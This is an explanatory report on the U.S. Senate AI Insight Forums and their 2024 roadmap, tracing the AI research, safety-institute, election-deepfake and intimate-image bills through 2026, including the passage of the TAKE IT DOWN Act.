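# What came of the Schumer AI Insight Forums: bills, laws and influence, 2024 to 2026

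## What the forums and the roadmap asked Congress to do

The AI Insight Forums were nine closed meetings on artificial intelligence that Chuck Schumer, a Democrat from New York and then Senate majority leader, convened between September and December 2023. More than 150 company executives, researchers, union leaders and civil rights advocates told senators what they thought Congress should do about the technology. Schumer organized the meetings with Republicans Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana and Democrat Martin Heinrich of New Mexico. On 15 May 2024 this working group published a 31-page report, "Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence", usually called the roadmap. It lists requests, most of them to Senate committees, and contains no draft legislation.

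### The nine forums

The senators began with three senators-only briefings, which Schumer (2023) announced in a letter to colleagues on 6 June 2023. One covered the current state of AI, one its frontier, and one its use by the military and intelligence agencies. The military and intelligence briefing, held in July, was the first classified session on AI for the whole Senate.

For the next stage, Schumer wanted "the best of the best sitting at the table, talking to one another" while senators and their staffs listened, VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported. He preferred this to ordinary hearings, at which senators take turns questioning a few witnesses in public. *As Musk and Zuckerberg visit the Senate to advise on AI policy* (Confino, 2023) reports that he also cited the need for expert advice in so technical a field and likened the process to the one behind the CHIPS and Science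 Act, the 2022 semiconductor law. In the roadmap, the four senators added candor as a reason, saying they had hoped for an "unvarnished discussion" among people who seldom meet. Of these reasons, only candor explains why the forums were held behind closed doors, since experts can also talk to one another with reporters in the room.

The first forum, on 13 September 2023, shaped the public image of all nine. The guests included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Bill Gates and Sam Altman of OpenAI, along with the heads of the AFL-CIO, the country's main union federation, and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights. Each spoke for three minutes on a topic of their choice, and then Schumer and Rounds led a discussion, Jalonick and O'Brien (2023) of the Associated Press reported in *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others*. More than 65 senators came, but only the four organizers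 could ask questions, a rule that applied throughout the series, according to MeriTalk, a government technology outlet. When Schumer asked whether government should have a role in overseeing AI, all the guests raised their hands. They agreed on little else. Several companies favored licenses for AI systems, for instance, but IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, opposed them.

The remaining meetings were shorter and drew far fewer senators. They covered innovation (24 October), the workforce and "high impact" uses such as lending and hiring (1 November), elections, privacy and liability (8 November), transparency and copyright (29 November), and catastrophic risk and national security (6 December). *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023), the fullest outside account, lists two senators besides the organizers at the session on "doomsday scenarios" and five at the one on national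 security.

Miller's tracker also gives a rough breakdown of the 108 guests at the first six forums, with 44 from industry, nearly 40 from civil society (which here includes unions and think tanks) and 14 from universities. But industry supplied about 60 percent of the guests at the first forum, and the 21 people at the last one came largely from technology and defense, with only two civil liberties groups and one union represented. The complaint that companies dominated therefore fits the most visible meeting better than the series as a whole. Head counts also don't capture what some participants noticed. At the doomsday session, Schumer asked each guest for a probability of catastrophe, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell told Miller that almost everyone who answered zero had a financial interest in the matter.

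### What the roadmap asked for

The working group did not propose a comprehensive AI law, meaning one statute with general duties for developers or users across sectors. Shortly before the roadmap's publication, Schumer said the Senate would not wait for "one huge comprehensive plan" and that each committee would turn the parts in its field into bills, as Miller, Lennett and Hendrix (2024) reported in *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap*. He had already described the committees as "the key drivers" of legislation in a July 2023 letter announcing the forums.

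The largest request concerned money. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group asked the Appropriations Committee, which writes the spending bills, to reach as soon as possible a level of "at least $32 billion per year for (non-defense) AI innovation". The number came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that Congress had created and that had finished its work in 2021. Some press reports gave the $32 billion as a total over three years; the text of the roadmap makes it an annual figure. Defense spending would come on top, with no amount attached. In the meantime the senators wanted emergency appropriations to narrow the gap, for purposes that included:

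- research across the civilian agencies, and parts of the CHIPS and Science Act that Congress had authorized but not fully funded;
- the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared pool of computing power and data for researchers, which a bill called the CREATE AI Act would put into law;
- testing work at the standards agency NIST, including its AI Safety Institute, the federal office that tests advanced AI models;
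- prize competitions, and better staff and software for the bureau that enforces export controls.

The senators were unusually direct in supporting "a strong comprehensive federal data privacy law" that would limit how much data companies collect, give consumers rights over it and cover data brokers. They were more cautious about elections, encouraging committees and companies to advance watermarking and provenance records, which show where an image or recording came from. They also urged companies to put protections in place before the November 2024 vote and sought grants to help local election offices prepare. The passage on elections names no bill, although several on deceptive political advertising were already before the Senate.

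Much of the rest of the roadmap lists topics for study. The working group said existing consumer protection and civil rights laws should apply to AI, and asked committees to find and close gaps in them. It wanted legislation on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and on worker retraining. It also wanted Congress to consider bills on intimate deepfakes, children's safety online, the use of a person's voice or likeness, and a ban on social scoring. For the most capable systems, it favored a "capabilities-based" risk regime, in which obligations depend on what a system can do rather than on factors such as how much computation was used to train it. It asked committees to work out when it would make sense to require testing before release, but did not call for such a requirement itself.

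Throughout the roadmap, the senators asked committees to "consider", "explore" or "investigate" matters, so a committee that considered a matter and then dropped it would have done what they asked. The roadmap lists only about half a dozen pending bills by number. They deal with research computing, prize competitions, small-business loans, labor statistics and a review of financial regulation. The provisions that the working group singled out would not have restricted what an AI company may build or sell.

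### The path of a Senate bill

Even a firm request to a committee must clear many steps to become law. After a senator introduces a bill, it goes to the committee with jurisdiction, whose chair decides whether to hold a markup, the meeting at which members amend the bill and vote on it. Bills the committee approves go on the calendar, the list of measures ready for the full Senate, but many get no further. The majority leader largely controls which ones reach the floor. There a contested bill usually needs 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and the procedure can take days. Unanimous consent is faster and needs no recorded vote, but any one senator can block it. The House must then approve the same text and the president must sign it. Sponsors who cannot get floor time often try to attach their measure to a must-pass bill, such as the annual defense bill or a spending bill. Bills that have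 not passed die when the two-year Congress ends in January, so Congress leaves many deals to the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and that deadline. The roadmap came out in an election year, with less than eight months left in that Congress. Committees voted on AI bills that July, and negotiations over a year-end agreement collapsed in December.

### Reception in May 2024

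Industry groups and some think tanks welcomed the roadmap. IBM's Krishna, who had spoken at the first forum, said the company would "help bring this roadmap to life". Todd O'Boyle of Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, was pleased that it did not call for a single federal AI agency. Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a guest at the doomsday forum, took its emphasis on investment as a sign that Congress had learned from Europe, which Omaar thought had regulated too strictly. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, praised the senators for balancing AI's promise against its risks.

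Civil society groups mostly disliked the roadmap. *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) collects twenty statements, and some of the harshest came from people who had taken part in the forums. Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, objected that a year of closed meetings had produced a text without corporate accountability or protections for fundamental rights. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University, another contributor to the Blueprint, complained that the senators had ignored the executive branch's existing work and had favored narrow technical research, although many participants had asked for broader studies of AI in society.

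Discrimination was the most common specific complaint. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) pointed to documented errors in the software that landlords and employers use to screen people, and contrasted them with a sentence in which the working group merely "acknowledges that some have concerns about the potential for disparate impact". The quotation is accurate but omits nearby passages in which the senators wrote that AI should not violate antidiscrimination law and that regulators need access to the information needed to enforce it. The senators offered nothing like the ACLU's own list: notice to the people affected, mandatory audits, and a duty to withdraw systems whose harms nobody can fix. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, likewise found "minimal calls for explicit guardrails".

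Several critics saw industry influence in the roadmap. Evan Greer, director of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, likened the text to the work of "Big Tech lobbyists" in *Schumer's new AI framework reads like it was written by Sam Altman* (2024). Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, made a more testable argument that, without conditions, $32 billion a year for research could flow to the few firms that sell computing infrastructure and so entrench them. They also called the forums a "stalling tactic" that had diverted the momentum for regulation. Courtney Radsch of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, noted that the senators never mentioned market concentration. None of this proves that companies shaped the text. The roadmap does make firm requests for funding and tentative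 ones for rules, but one would also expect that from two Democrats and two Republicans who wrote down only what all four could accept.

A few reactions fit neither camp. Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center, thought the senators had paid too much attention to speculative catastrophes, and objected to the idea of classifying powerful AI systems much as the government classifies nuclear secrets. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who had attended the innovation forum, reserved judgment. She thought the main test was whether the four senators would now help pass the protections on their own list.

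### The objection to closed doors

The complaint about secrecy predates the forums. In June 2023 the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a nonprofit that assesses governments' AI policies, and the youth group Encode Justice wrote to Schumer about the senators-only briefings. They supported bipartisan legislation but insisted that "the work of the Congress should be conducted in the open", and asked Schumer to release the briefing materials and open later meetings to the public.

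The first forum still met behind closed doors, and senators from both parties criticized it. The Washington Examiner's *Schumer AI forum draws ire of Big Tech foes in the Senate* reported that Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat on Schumer's leadership team, wanted technology billionaires to lobby "out in public". Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, stayed away from what he called a "giant cocktail party for big tech". Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher who attended, told Jalonick and O'Brien that the organizers had been careful about balance, and that what mattered was whom senators would listen to afterwards.

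The working group replies that the forums were never a substitute for public hearings. The roadmap describes them as a "complement" to past and ongoing committee work, useful because AI falls under no single committee. There is good evidence for this, since Miller's tracker records public hearings on AI in a Judiciary subcommittee, the Commerce Committee and the Homeland Security Committee in the week of the first forum alone. The roadmap's appendix also links to participants' written statements, so anyone can read what they submitted, though not what they said to one another. The reply is less convincing given that Schumer promoted the forums in 2023 by arguing that the usual hearings would not be enough.

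Between 2023 and 2026, the objection to secrecy shifted from principle to consequences. In 2023 the Center for AI and Digital Policy argued that secrecy was wrong in itself. In May 2024 its president, Merve Hickok, argued that it had let the powerful get their way. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) appeared on 30 November, while Senate Democrats were deciding whether Schumer should lead their new majority. It acknowledged that Schumer blamed Republicans for abandoning negotiations, but argued that "the closed-door hearings contributed to the outcome", the failure of the main bills, because without public hearings neither the press nor the public understood the proposals or the need to act.

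Committees did hold public hearings on AI, so the premise is wrong if taken literally, but the most prominent discussions did take place out of public view. It is harder to show that this caused the bills to fail. Hickok wrote in 2024 that poll after poll showed Americans worried about AI and in favor of guardrails, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that the bills failed because the public didn't know action was needed. Hickok and Rotenberg could answer that people feared AI in general but had never heard of the particular bills, so senators could let them fail without political consequences.

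Polling on specific bills would help settle that, as would accounts from senators or staff of a measure that lost support because constituents weren't asking about it. It would be better still to compare how far AI bills with a public hearing got against similar bills without one in the same Congress. AI Now's charge of stalling would need different evidence, such as committee chairs postponing markups while they waited for the roadmap. A bill that had a public hearing, cleared its committee in open session and then failed because one senator objected would count against secrecy as the cause.

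## Bills on AI research, standards and the AI Safety Institute

By May 2024, senators had already introduced bills on two of the roadmap's main requests, research computing and testing. Heinrich, Young, Rounds and Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, had introduced the CREATE AI Act in July 2023, before the first forum. Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, had introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act in April 2024. The committee approved both bills with bipartisan support on 31 July 2024, but they expired the following January without a full Senate vote.

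### The Future of AI Innovation Act

The AI Safety Institute existed because of President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, so a later president could close it without Congress. In July 2024 the Republican Party adopted a platform promising to repeal the order, MeriTalk reported. The Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (S. 4178) would have written the institute into the law that governs NIST. Young was the bill's lead Republican. Schumer cosponsored it, as did Republicans Marsha Blackburn, Roger Wicker and, later, Rounds.

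The version the committee approved would have given NIST 90 days to set up the institute. Its staff would have helped companies and agencies develop "voluntary best practices" for assessing AI systems, using public information or information that companies chose to share. They would also have supported red-teaming (testing a system by attacking it), developed ways to detect and label AI-generated content, and checked whether existing AI tests measure what they should. Companies' confidential material would have been exempt from freedom of information requests. A separate clause denied NIST's director any new enforcement power.

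The bill also provided for test facilities, called testbeds, which NIST and the Department of Energy would have run with the national laboratories. The testbeds would have given priority to security, including whether an AI system could conduct cyberattacks by itself or add to chemical, biological or nuclear threats. Testing would have been voluntary for developers of foundation models, the large models that companies adapt to many tasks. The program would have ended after seven years. Other parts of the bill called for prize competitions, better public datasets, cooperation with allies on technical standards, and a report on federal rules that hold back AI innovation.

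Cantwell's original text was somewhat broader. It would have required the institute to write voluntary guidelines for tracking incidents in which AI caused harm and for keeping AI systems from violating privacy and other rights. The committee's version does not include either task in its list of the institute's functions. Companies could have ignored the institute's advice under either text.

### The CREATE AI Act

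The CREATE AI Act, S. 2714, addressed the cost of the computing power that AI research requires. It would have made the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) permanent. The National Science Foundation (NSF) had been running it as a two-year pilot since January 2024, offering researchers software and training as well as computing power, according to Axios (2024). The bill would have added a management office, rules on who may use the resource, privacy and security requirements, and a fee schedule, according to BillTrack50 (2024). Stanford HAI's *Can the CREATE AI Act Pass the Finish Line?* (2024) named academics, nonprofit researchers and startups as the intended users.

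### The markup of 31 July 2024

DLA Piper (2024) noted that the Commerce Committee had planned to vote on both bills in May but pulled them from the agenda. It finally voted days before the Senate's August recess. The Senate Commerce Committee (2024) lists ten AI bills among those it approved that day. Some outside tallies are lower. MeriTalk counted eight, leaving out a bill on technical standards and the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which concerned intimate deepfakes. The committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act by voice vote and the CREATE AI Act by 19 to 7, the only recorded vote on final approval of any of the ten.

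Most of the other bills also relied on guidance and coordination. The VET AI Act, led by Colorado Democrat John Hickenlooper, would have had NIST write voluntary guidelines for outside evaluators who check companies' claims about their AI systems. The TEST AI Act, from New Mexico Democrat Ben Ray Luján, would have set up testbeds at NIST and the Department of Energy, much as Cantwell's bill would have.

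A bill by John Thune, the South Dakota Republican who became majority leader in 2025, went further. According to the Office of Sen. John Thune's *Thune Applauds Passage of Bipartisan AI Bill in Senate Commerce Committee* (2024), companies using AI for "critical-impact" purposes would have had to assess its risks and certify that they met Commerce Department standards. Those using "high-impact" systems would have had to file transparency reports. The law firm Mintz, in *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (2024), wrote that only the TAKE IT DOWN Act would have changed substantive law, which seems inconsistent with the duties in Thune's bill. The Homeland Security Committee had its own bill, the PREPARED for AI Act, on how federal agencies assess and buy AI. It reached the Senate calendar in December, according to The Lobby News' *PREPARED for AI Act* (2024).

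The main opponent was Ted Cruz of Texas, the committee's senior Republican. In an opening statement titled *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, Cruz accused the committee of following Europe toward "heavy-handed AI regulation". He said large AI companies exaggerate the dangers of their products, place former employees in government to write the rules, then applaud the result because it protects them from smaller competitors. He called this regulatory capture and warned that it would drive innovation to China. He argued that Congress should pass only "incremental and targeted" laws and gave his own TAKE IT DOWN Act as the model.

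Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reported that OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft had endorsed Cantwell's bill that week. Their support fits Cruz's theory, but the companies may simply have had little to fear from an institute with no power over them. Cruz had better reason to worry about later regulation. MeriTalk reported his objection that Biden's order had NIST guiding other agencies and industry in developing standards "by which to regulate AI". A voluntary standard can become binding when another agency writes it into a rule or a contract, and the bill's enforcement clause limited only NIST's director.

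The committee adopted one far-reaching Cruz amendment by voice vote, and it became section 304 of the bill. Within a week of enactment, the president would have had to prohibit federal agencies from adopting policies that encourage any of thirteen ideas. Nine concern race and sex in general, such as the idea that the United States is fundamentally racist. The other four concern AI. Agencies could not have encouraged developers to:

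- design systems to prevent disparate impacts, meaning worse results for a protected group whether or not anyone intends them;
- modify input data for the same purpose;
- assess such effects before putting a system into use.

The amendment would also have barred agencies from promoting federal reviews of developers' data for bias or misinformation. Its text restricts agencies' policies and places no duty on AI systems or their developers, although IT Brew (2024) described it as a limit on what generative AI may say about race.

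Venkatasubramanian, who had criticized the roadmap in May, said the amendment would destroy Cantwell's bill and gut Biden's order. A committee spokesperson said Cantwell had accepted it to avoid delay, "knowing there will be many opportunities to fix the legislation". Section 304 was still in the text in December. Section 305, which would have made outside fellows and contractors certify that they were not performing core government functions, may also have been Cruz's. The bill doesn't name the section's author, but the requirement fits Cruz's complaint about companies placing people in government.

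Cruz's most sweeping proposal, which failed, would have replaced the entire bill with a ten-year moratorium on Biden's order, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and anything similar. Axios reported that no other senator supported it. The moratorium would have applied to federal policy, unlike the better-known 2025 proposal to suspend state AI laws.

### The year-end negotiations

With little floor time left, Schumer hoped to attach AI bills to must-pass legislation in December. In October he opened talks with Senate Republican leader Mitch McConnell, House Speaker Mike Johnson and House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries, according to Bloomberg Law's *Year-end AI bill gains steam, but Congress has challenges ahead* (2024). The House had versions of both bills. Its Science Committee had approved nine AI bills in September, including the CREATE AI Act. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat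 Ted Lieu, both of California, sponsored a counterpart to Cantwell's bill that would have renamed the institute.

By election day, 5 November, the talks centered on research and development. Axios (2024) listed both main bills and one on AI at the Department of Energy as candidates, and reported that negotiators had left bias, disinformation, copyright and job losses for the following year. So they had set aside most of the contentious subjects before the Republican election victories. A person familiar with the talks said they were going well, although Johnson had said he was very wary of "red tape".

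Republicans won the White House and the Senate in the election and kept the House. A week later, Axios (2024) reported that Republicans had little incentive to make a deal when they could wait until January, while Democrats' main priority was confirming Biden's judicial nominees. The annual defense bill was the only realistic vehicle left. Some Republicans still wanted a deal. Obernolte told NOTUS he was "highly confident" that at least part of the bill on the institute would pass (*Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation*). Rounds, who had just become a cosponsor, argued that the government couldn't afford to have every agency hire its own AI experts and should gather them at NIST.

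Dowdall wrote in *Congress makes incremental progress on AI policy*, for the National Association of Counties, that the talks had reportedly collapsed by the first week of December. On 7 December the Armed Services committees released the final defense bill, which contained neither measure.

Cantwell did not formally report the bills to the Senate, the step that puts a measure on the calendar, until December, more than four months after the markup. The CREATE AI Act went on the calendar on 17 December, according to FastDemocracy's *CREATE AI Act of 2024* (2024), and the Future of AI Innovation Act followed on 18 December, the day Congress passed the defense bill.

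### The dispute over blame

On 10 December, Schumer said on the Senate floor that he and Johnson had agreed the committees should keep working toward a deal by the end of the year, but that after the election "Senate Republicans chose to walk away from the bipartisan negotiations". Later in the speech, he blamed only a "handful" of them, thanked Young and Rounds, and said his talks with Johnson were continuing (Congressional Record, 2024).

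The narrower accusation has better support. According to Axios, a few Republican holdouts in the Senate, including Cruz, kept the bills out of must-pass legislation. Young's frustration also suggests that the party was divided. He offered to rename and edit the bill, and said nobody had ever made "a substantive objection to it".

But Cruz did object to the substance of the bills, telling Axios that he saw them as an extension of the Biden administration's and Democrats' regulatory approach. He had argued much the same in July, so he did not invent the reason after the election. His bargaining position had grown stronger since October, when he was a minority member whose objections the leaders might have bargained away. By December he was about to become chairman, and the incoming president had promised to repeal Biden's order.

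In The American Spectator's *Chuck Schumer Is Dead Wrong on AI* (2024), the technology analyst Mark Anthony also made a free-market argument, warning that the downsides of regulation are easy to miss because they include useful products that nobody ever builds. That can be true of binding rules, but Anthony mostly defended software that recommends rents and hotel prices, which the two main bills did not regulate. Cruz's argument about capture was more relevant because it addressed the institute that Congress was considering.

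Schumer can fairly say that Republican holdouts kept the bills out of the defense bill, but he also had higher priorities. As majority leader until January, he could have tried to bring the bills to the floor, but he never did. Axios had suggested on election day that he might stage a vote to expose Republican opposition. Getting past a determined objector would have taken floor time that he was using for nominations. The night before his AI speech, he had moved to end debate on two nominees to the National Labor Relations Board.

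### What passed instead

The defense bill of December 2024 did contain AI provisions, the first and probably the only ones that Congress passed in 2023 and 2024, according to Mintz's *Congress Passes Defense Bill with AI Provisions* (2024). They concern the military's own use of AI. Akin's *Lawmakers Advance AI Provisions in Must-Pass Defense Bill* (2024), another law firm's guide, goes through them section by section. Among other things, Congress told the Defense Department to:

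- appoint an official to define and identify its AI workforce;
- identify AI models that would threaten national security if an adversary got hold of them, and plan how to keep them out of adversaries' hands;
- run pilot projects on AI in biotechnology, shipyards and contract administration;
- expand its computing infrastructure and form a working group on AI with allies.

Congress also affirmed the existing policy that a human must stay "in the loop" for actions critical to carrying out a president's decisions on nuclear weapons. Schumer welcomed the defense bill for promoting military AI. The working group's roadmap had rejected a single comprehensive law, although Mintz contrasted these provisions with the "comprehensive AI legislation" it said the group had wanted. The provisions also fall short of the roadmap's more modest civilian requests, including a permanent NAIRR.

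The House's bipartisan AI task force, led by Obernolte and Lieu, published its report on 17 December. Like the roadmap, the report favored separate measures for each sector over one general statute, and it made 89 recommendations. Axios reported before publication that it would include a section on civil rights but that no bills were mentioned. Representative Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, said the report referred to the CREATE AI Act throughout. It came out less than three weeks before that Congress ended, so its recommendations were in effect for the next one.

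### The bills after 2024

In 2025 the Trump administration turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Young and Cantwell reintroduced their bill for the renamed office as S. 3952 on 26 February 2026, and Blackburn and Hickenlooper were again among the sponsors. The bill would have CAISI develop voluntary standards and benchmarks with industry, and it kept the testbeds and prize competitions, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill*. In July the bill was still in the Commerce Committee, which Cruz now chaired, according to PolicySoup's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026).

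The CREATE AI Act has advanced further. Obernolte and Virginia Democrat Don Beyer reintroduced it in the House in March 2025, and its original four sponsors reintroduced it in the Senate in April 2026. The House Science Committee approved the House version 29 to 0 on 25 June 2026, according to LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025). At the same markup, the committee advanced a bill to give CAISI a basis in law, Roll Call (2026) reported. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, hoped the full House would vote on the bills before this Congress ends in January 2027, but complained that Republicans had blocked Democratic proposals on young people's exposure to AI and on data centers.

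Obernolte has also put CAISI and NAIRR into a broader draft bill with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The draft would override many state AI laws, so two fairly popular programs could become tied to a much harder fight over preemption.

### Money after the roadmap

None of the bills on NAIRR or the institute would have brought federal spending close to the roadmap's target of $32 billion a year for civilian AI. In late 2024, when Congress was considering whether to make the institute permanent, the institute was running on a $10 million grant. Neither Cantwell's bill nor its House counterpart included dedicated funding. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat on the House task force, told NOTUS that without more money such legislation was "just noise". That is too harsh, since a law would have protected the institute from abolition by executive order, but the institute would still have needed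 funding to test anything.

The 2025 House bill on NAIRR invites private companies to help the federal government pay for it, according to Nextgov's *New bill would codify an AI resource piloted under Biden* (2025). Private contributions might make the bill easier to pass, but they could also leave academic researchers more dependent on the large computing firms that AI Now had worried about.

Federal AI spending is hard to compare exactly with the $32 billion, because it is scattered across agencies' budgets and often forms part of larger research programs. The gap is still clearly large, since the NSF's entire budget for all fields of science was about $9 billion in 2024. In early December 2026 a stopgap law was holding government spending at 2026 levels until 11 December, the National Association of Counties reported, and Congress had not finished its spending bills for 2027.

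## Bills on election deepfakes, intimate images and privacy

Senators acted on elections sooner than on research. On 15 May 2024, hours after the working group published its roadmap, the Senate Rules Committee approved three bills on AI in elections. They were the first major AI bills to clear a committee that year, according to Axios (2024), but Congress enacted none of them. A year later, it enacted the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers intimate images shared without consent. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, was a lead sponsor of both that law and the election bills, so sponsorship does not explain their different outcomes.

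### The election bills

Klobuchar, who chaired the Rules Committee, sponsored the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act (S. 2770), which would have banned distributing materially deceptive AI-generated audio or video of federal candidates to influence an election or raise money. It exempted parody, satire and news reporting, and it let the depicted candidate sue. The AI Transparency in Elections Act (S. 3875), which she sponsored with Alaska Republican Lisa Murkowski, would have required a disclaimer on political ads that AI had substantially created or altered, not counting cropping or color editing. The third bill would have had the Election Assistance Commission, a federal agency that advises election offices, work with NIST on a report on AI's risks.

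The committee approved the third bill 11 to 0 and the other two 9 to 2, Feiner reported for The Verge. The 9-to-2 tallies exclude absent senators who voted by proxy, so they understate the opposition. Mitch McConnell and Ted Cruz both voted no by proxy, according to Democracy Docket's *Senate Committee Advances Bills Ensuring AI Does Not Impact Security*. Deb Fischer of Nebraska, the committee's senior Republican, said the ban would restrict unpaid political speech, a step she considered unprecedented in 50 years of campaign finance law. She also thought state legislatures were better placed to regulate the matter.

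On 31 July, the day the Commerce Committee approved its own AI bills, Klobuchar asked the full Senate to pass the ban and the disclaimer bill by unanimous consent. Fischer blocked both. According to the Congressional Record's *Unanimous Consent Request--S. 2770* (2024), she said the ban was "overly broad", used vague terms that would chill protected speech, and recycled parts of the For the People Act, a Democratic elections bill. She described it as prohibiting ads with AI-generated audio or visuals, including those made with common editing programs, but left out the requirement that the material be deceptive. Her point about vagueness is stronger, since a campaign might drop a lawful ad to avoid a possible lawsuit over what counts as deceptive.

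Her case against disclaimers was weaker. In the Congressional Record's *Unanimous Consent Request--S. 3875* (2024), she mostly compared the bill to two earlier Democratic bills on political advertising that, in her view, had failed because they burdened free speech. Klobuchar had argued that the Supreme Court had repeatedly upheld disclosure laws and that Republican-run Florida and Mississippi already required something similar for state races. She had also pointed to a video Elon Musk had posted the previous weekend, in which an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice said things Harris had never said. The ban would not have covered the video because it was parody, but the disclaimer bill would have required a notice to viewers that AI had made it.

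Some Republicans wanted less disclosure than existing agencies might require. That same day, a bill to stop the Federal Communications Commission from making rules on AI disclosure in political ads went on the Senate calendar.

Schumer told the Senate that the two Klobuchar bills reflected "good ideas" from the roadmap, according to the Congressional Record's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). But the roadmap can hardly have shaped the bills. Klobuchar introduced the ban on 12 September 2023, the day before the first forum, as Tech Policy Press' *Protect Elections From Deceptive AI Act* records, and the committee voted on both bills within hours of the roadmap's release. Klobuchar did draw on the forums to argue for legislation, saying that the session on elections had produced a consensus that a federal law was necessary. Only invited guests had taken part in that consensus, however, and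 Fischer's objection was enough to stop the bills.

The Rules Committee had held a hearing with witnesses from both parties and voted on the record, and Fischer gave her reasons on the Senate floor, so secrecy does not explain the bills' failure either. Their supporters included more than 40 national security experts and former officials, and OpenAI, Microsoft and IBM backed the ban.

Klobuchar hoped to reach an agreement with Fischer on disclaimers in the fall, but the bills expired in January 2025. She has since reintroduced the ban as S. 1213, and Joseph Morelle, a New York Democrat, has a disclaimer bill in the House. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers selected bills, lists both as still at introduction on 3 August 2026, three months before the midterm elections. Two newer Senate bills against deceptive AI content in elections,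 from Democrats Jeff Merkley and Adam Schiff, were at the same stage.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

Cruz wrote the TAKE IT DOWN Act and Klobuchar was its lead Democrat. It has two main parts:

- It is a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, whether the images are real or realistic fakes. Consenting to the making of an image does not count as consenting to its publication.
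- Social media and similar platforms must have a process for victims to request removal, and must take an image down within 48 hours of a valid request, along with known copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency, enforces this duty.

The removal duty was the larger change, because victims had struggled to get intimate images off websites under existing laws. Since 2022, they had been able to sue people who published real intimate images of them, but lawsuits are slow and expensive, and victims often don't know whom to sue. Nearly every state also had a law on such images, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz’s TAKE IT DOWN Act Clears Commerce Committee*, although only 29 explicitly covered deepfakes.

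The Commerce Committee approved the bill unanimously in July 2024. On 25 September Cruz tried to pass it by unanimous consent and said that 99 senators had no objection. Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, objected. Cruz then asked to pass a package of eight bills that he said he had negotiated with Schumer, and Booker blocked that too. According to the Congressional Record's *Unanimous Consent Requests* (2024), Booker wanted a law without "unintended criminal consequences" but did not name a provision that would cause them. Cruz had already said that the criminal language came word for word from Klobuchar's SHIELD Act, a bill on real images that Booker had helped negotiate and allowed to pass that summer. By early December Booker was a cosponsor, and the Senate passed the bill unanimously.

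The TAKE IT DOWN Act still had to pass the House, and the quickest route was the year-end spending bill. On 17 December congressional leaders released a 1,547-page text that would have funded the government until March. It included the Act but left out the other bills to regulate AI. Musk attacked the spending bill in dozens of posts the next day. President-elect Trump and Vice President-elect JD Vance then demanded a "streamlined" bill and a higher debt ceiling, and House Speaker Mike Johnson withdrew the deal, Axios (2024) reported. On 19 December House Republicans released a second version, endorsed by Trump, that dropped the Act and the other technology measures, according to Axios. Cruz asked the House to pass the Act separately, but it expired when that Congress ended.

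Cruz and Klobuchar reintroduced the bill in January 2025. The Senate passed it unanimously in February, and the House followed on 28 April by 409 to 2. *House OKs Anti-‘Revenge Porn’ Bill Backed by Melania Trump* (Caldwell, 2025) reported that Thomas Massie of Kentucky, one of the two Republicans who voted no, called it "ripe for abuse". His worry has some basis, because a platform with two days to decide and a large fine for deciding wrongly has reason to remove lawful images as well. Trump signed the bill on 19 May 2025.

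The criminal ban took effect at once, but platforms had a year to prepare for the removal duty. The FTC began enforcing that duty on 19 May 2026, with penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, and opened a website for complaints, according to its guidance (FTC, 2026). It also warned 12 companies whose "nudify" tools turn photographs of clothed people into sexual images, saying they appeared to have no removal process. In September the agency was asking victims to report platforms that had missed the 48-hour limit (FTC, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). These warnings and requests for complaints are little evidence of how quickly platforms now respond. To show that, the FTC would have to publish figures on removal requests and how long platforms took to act on them.

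### Who can claim credit for it

The forums' organizers can claim some credit for Cruz's TAKE IT DOWN Act. Their roadmap asked Congress to consider legislation on intimate deepfakes, and two of the four organizers, Todd Young and Martin Heinrich, cosponsored the bill. Schumer also agreed to the package that Booker blocked, which included the act as its only AI bill.

Most of the work on the bill happened outside the forums, however, and could have happened without them. Cruz was the leading critic of the AI bills that Schumer most wanted. He and Klobuchar adapted language from her earlier bill, and in June 2024 he held a public hearing in Dallas, where teenage victims testified. Nearly 90 organizations supported the bill, including victims' groups and a national police union. Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok also backed it, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Unanimously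 Passes Cruz-Klobuchar Bill Stopping AI ‘Revenge Porn’*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), the country's largest business lobby, called it "the right approach to regulating AI" because it was bipartisan and narrow.

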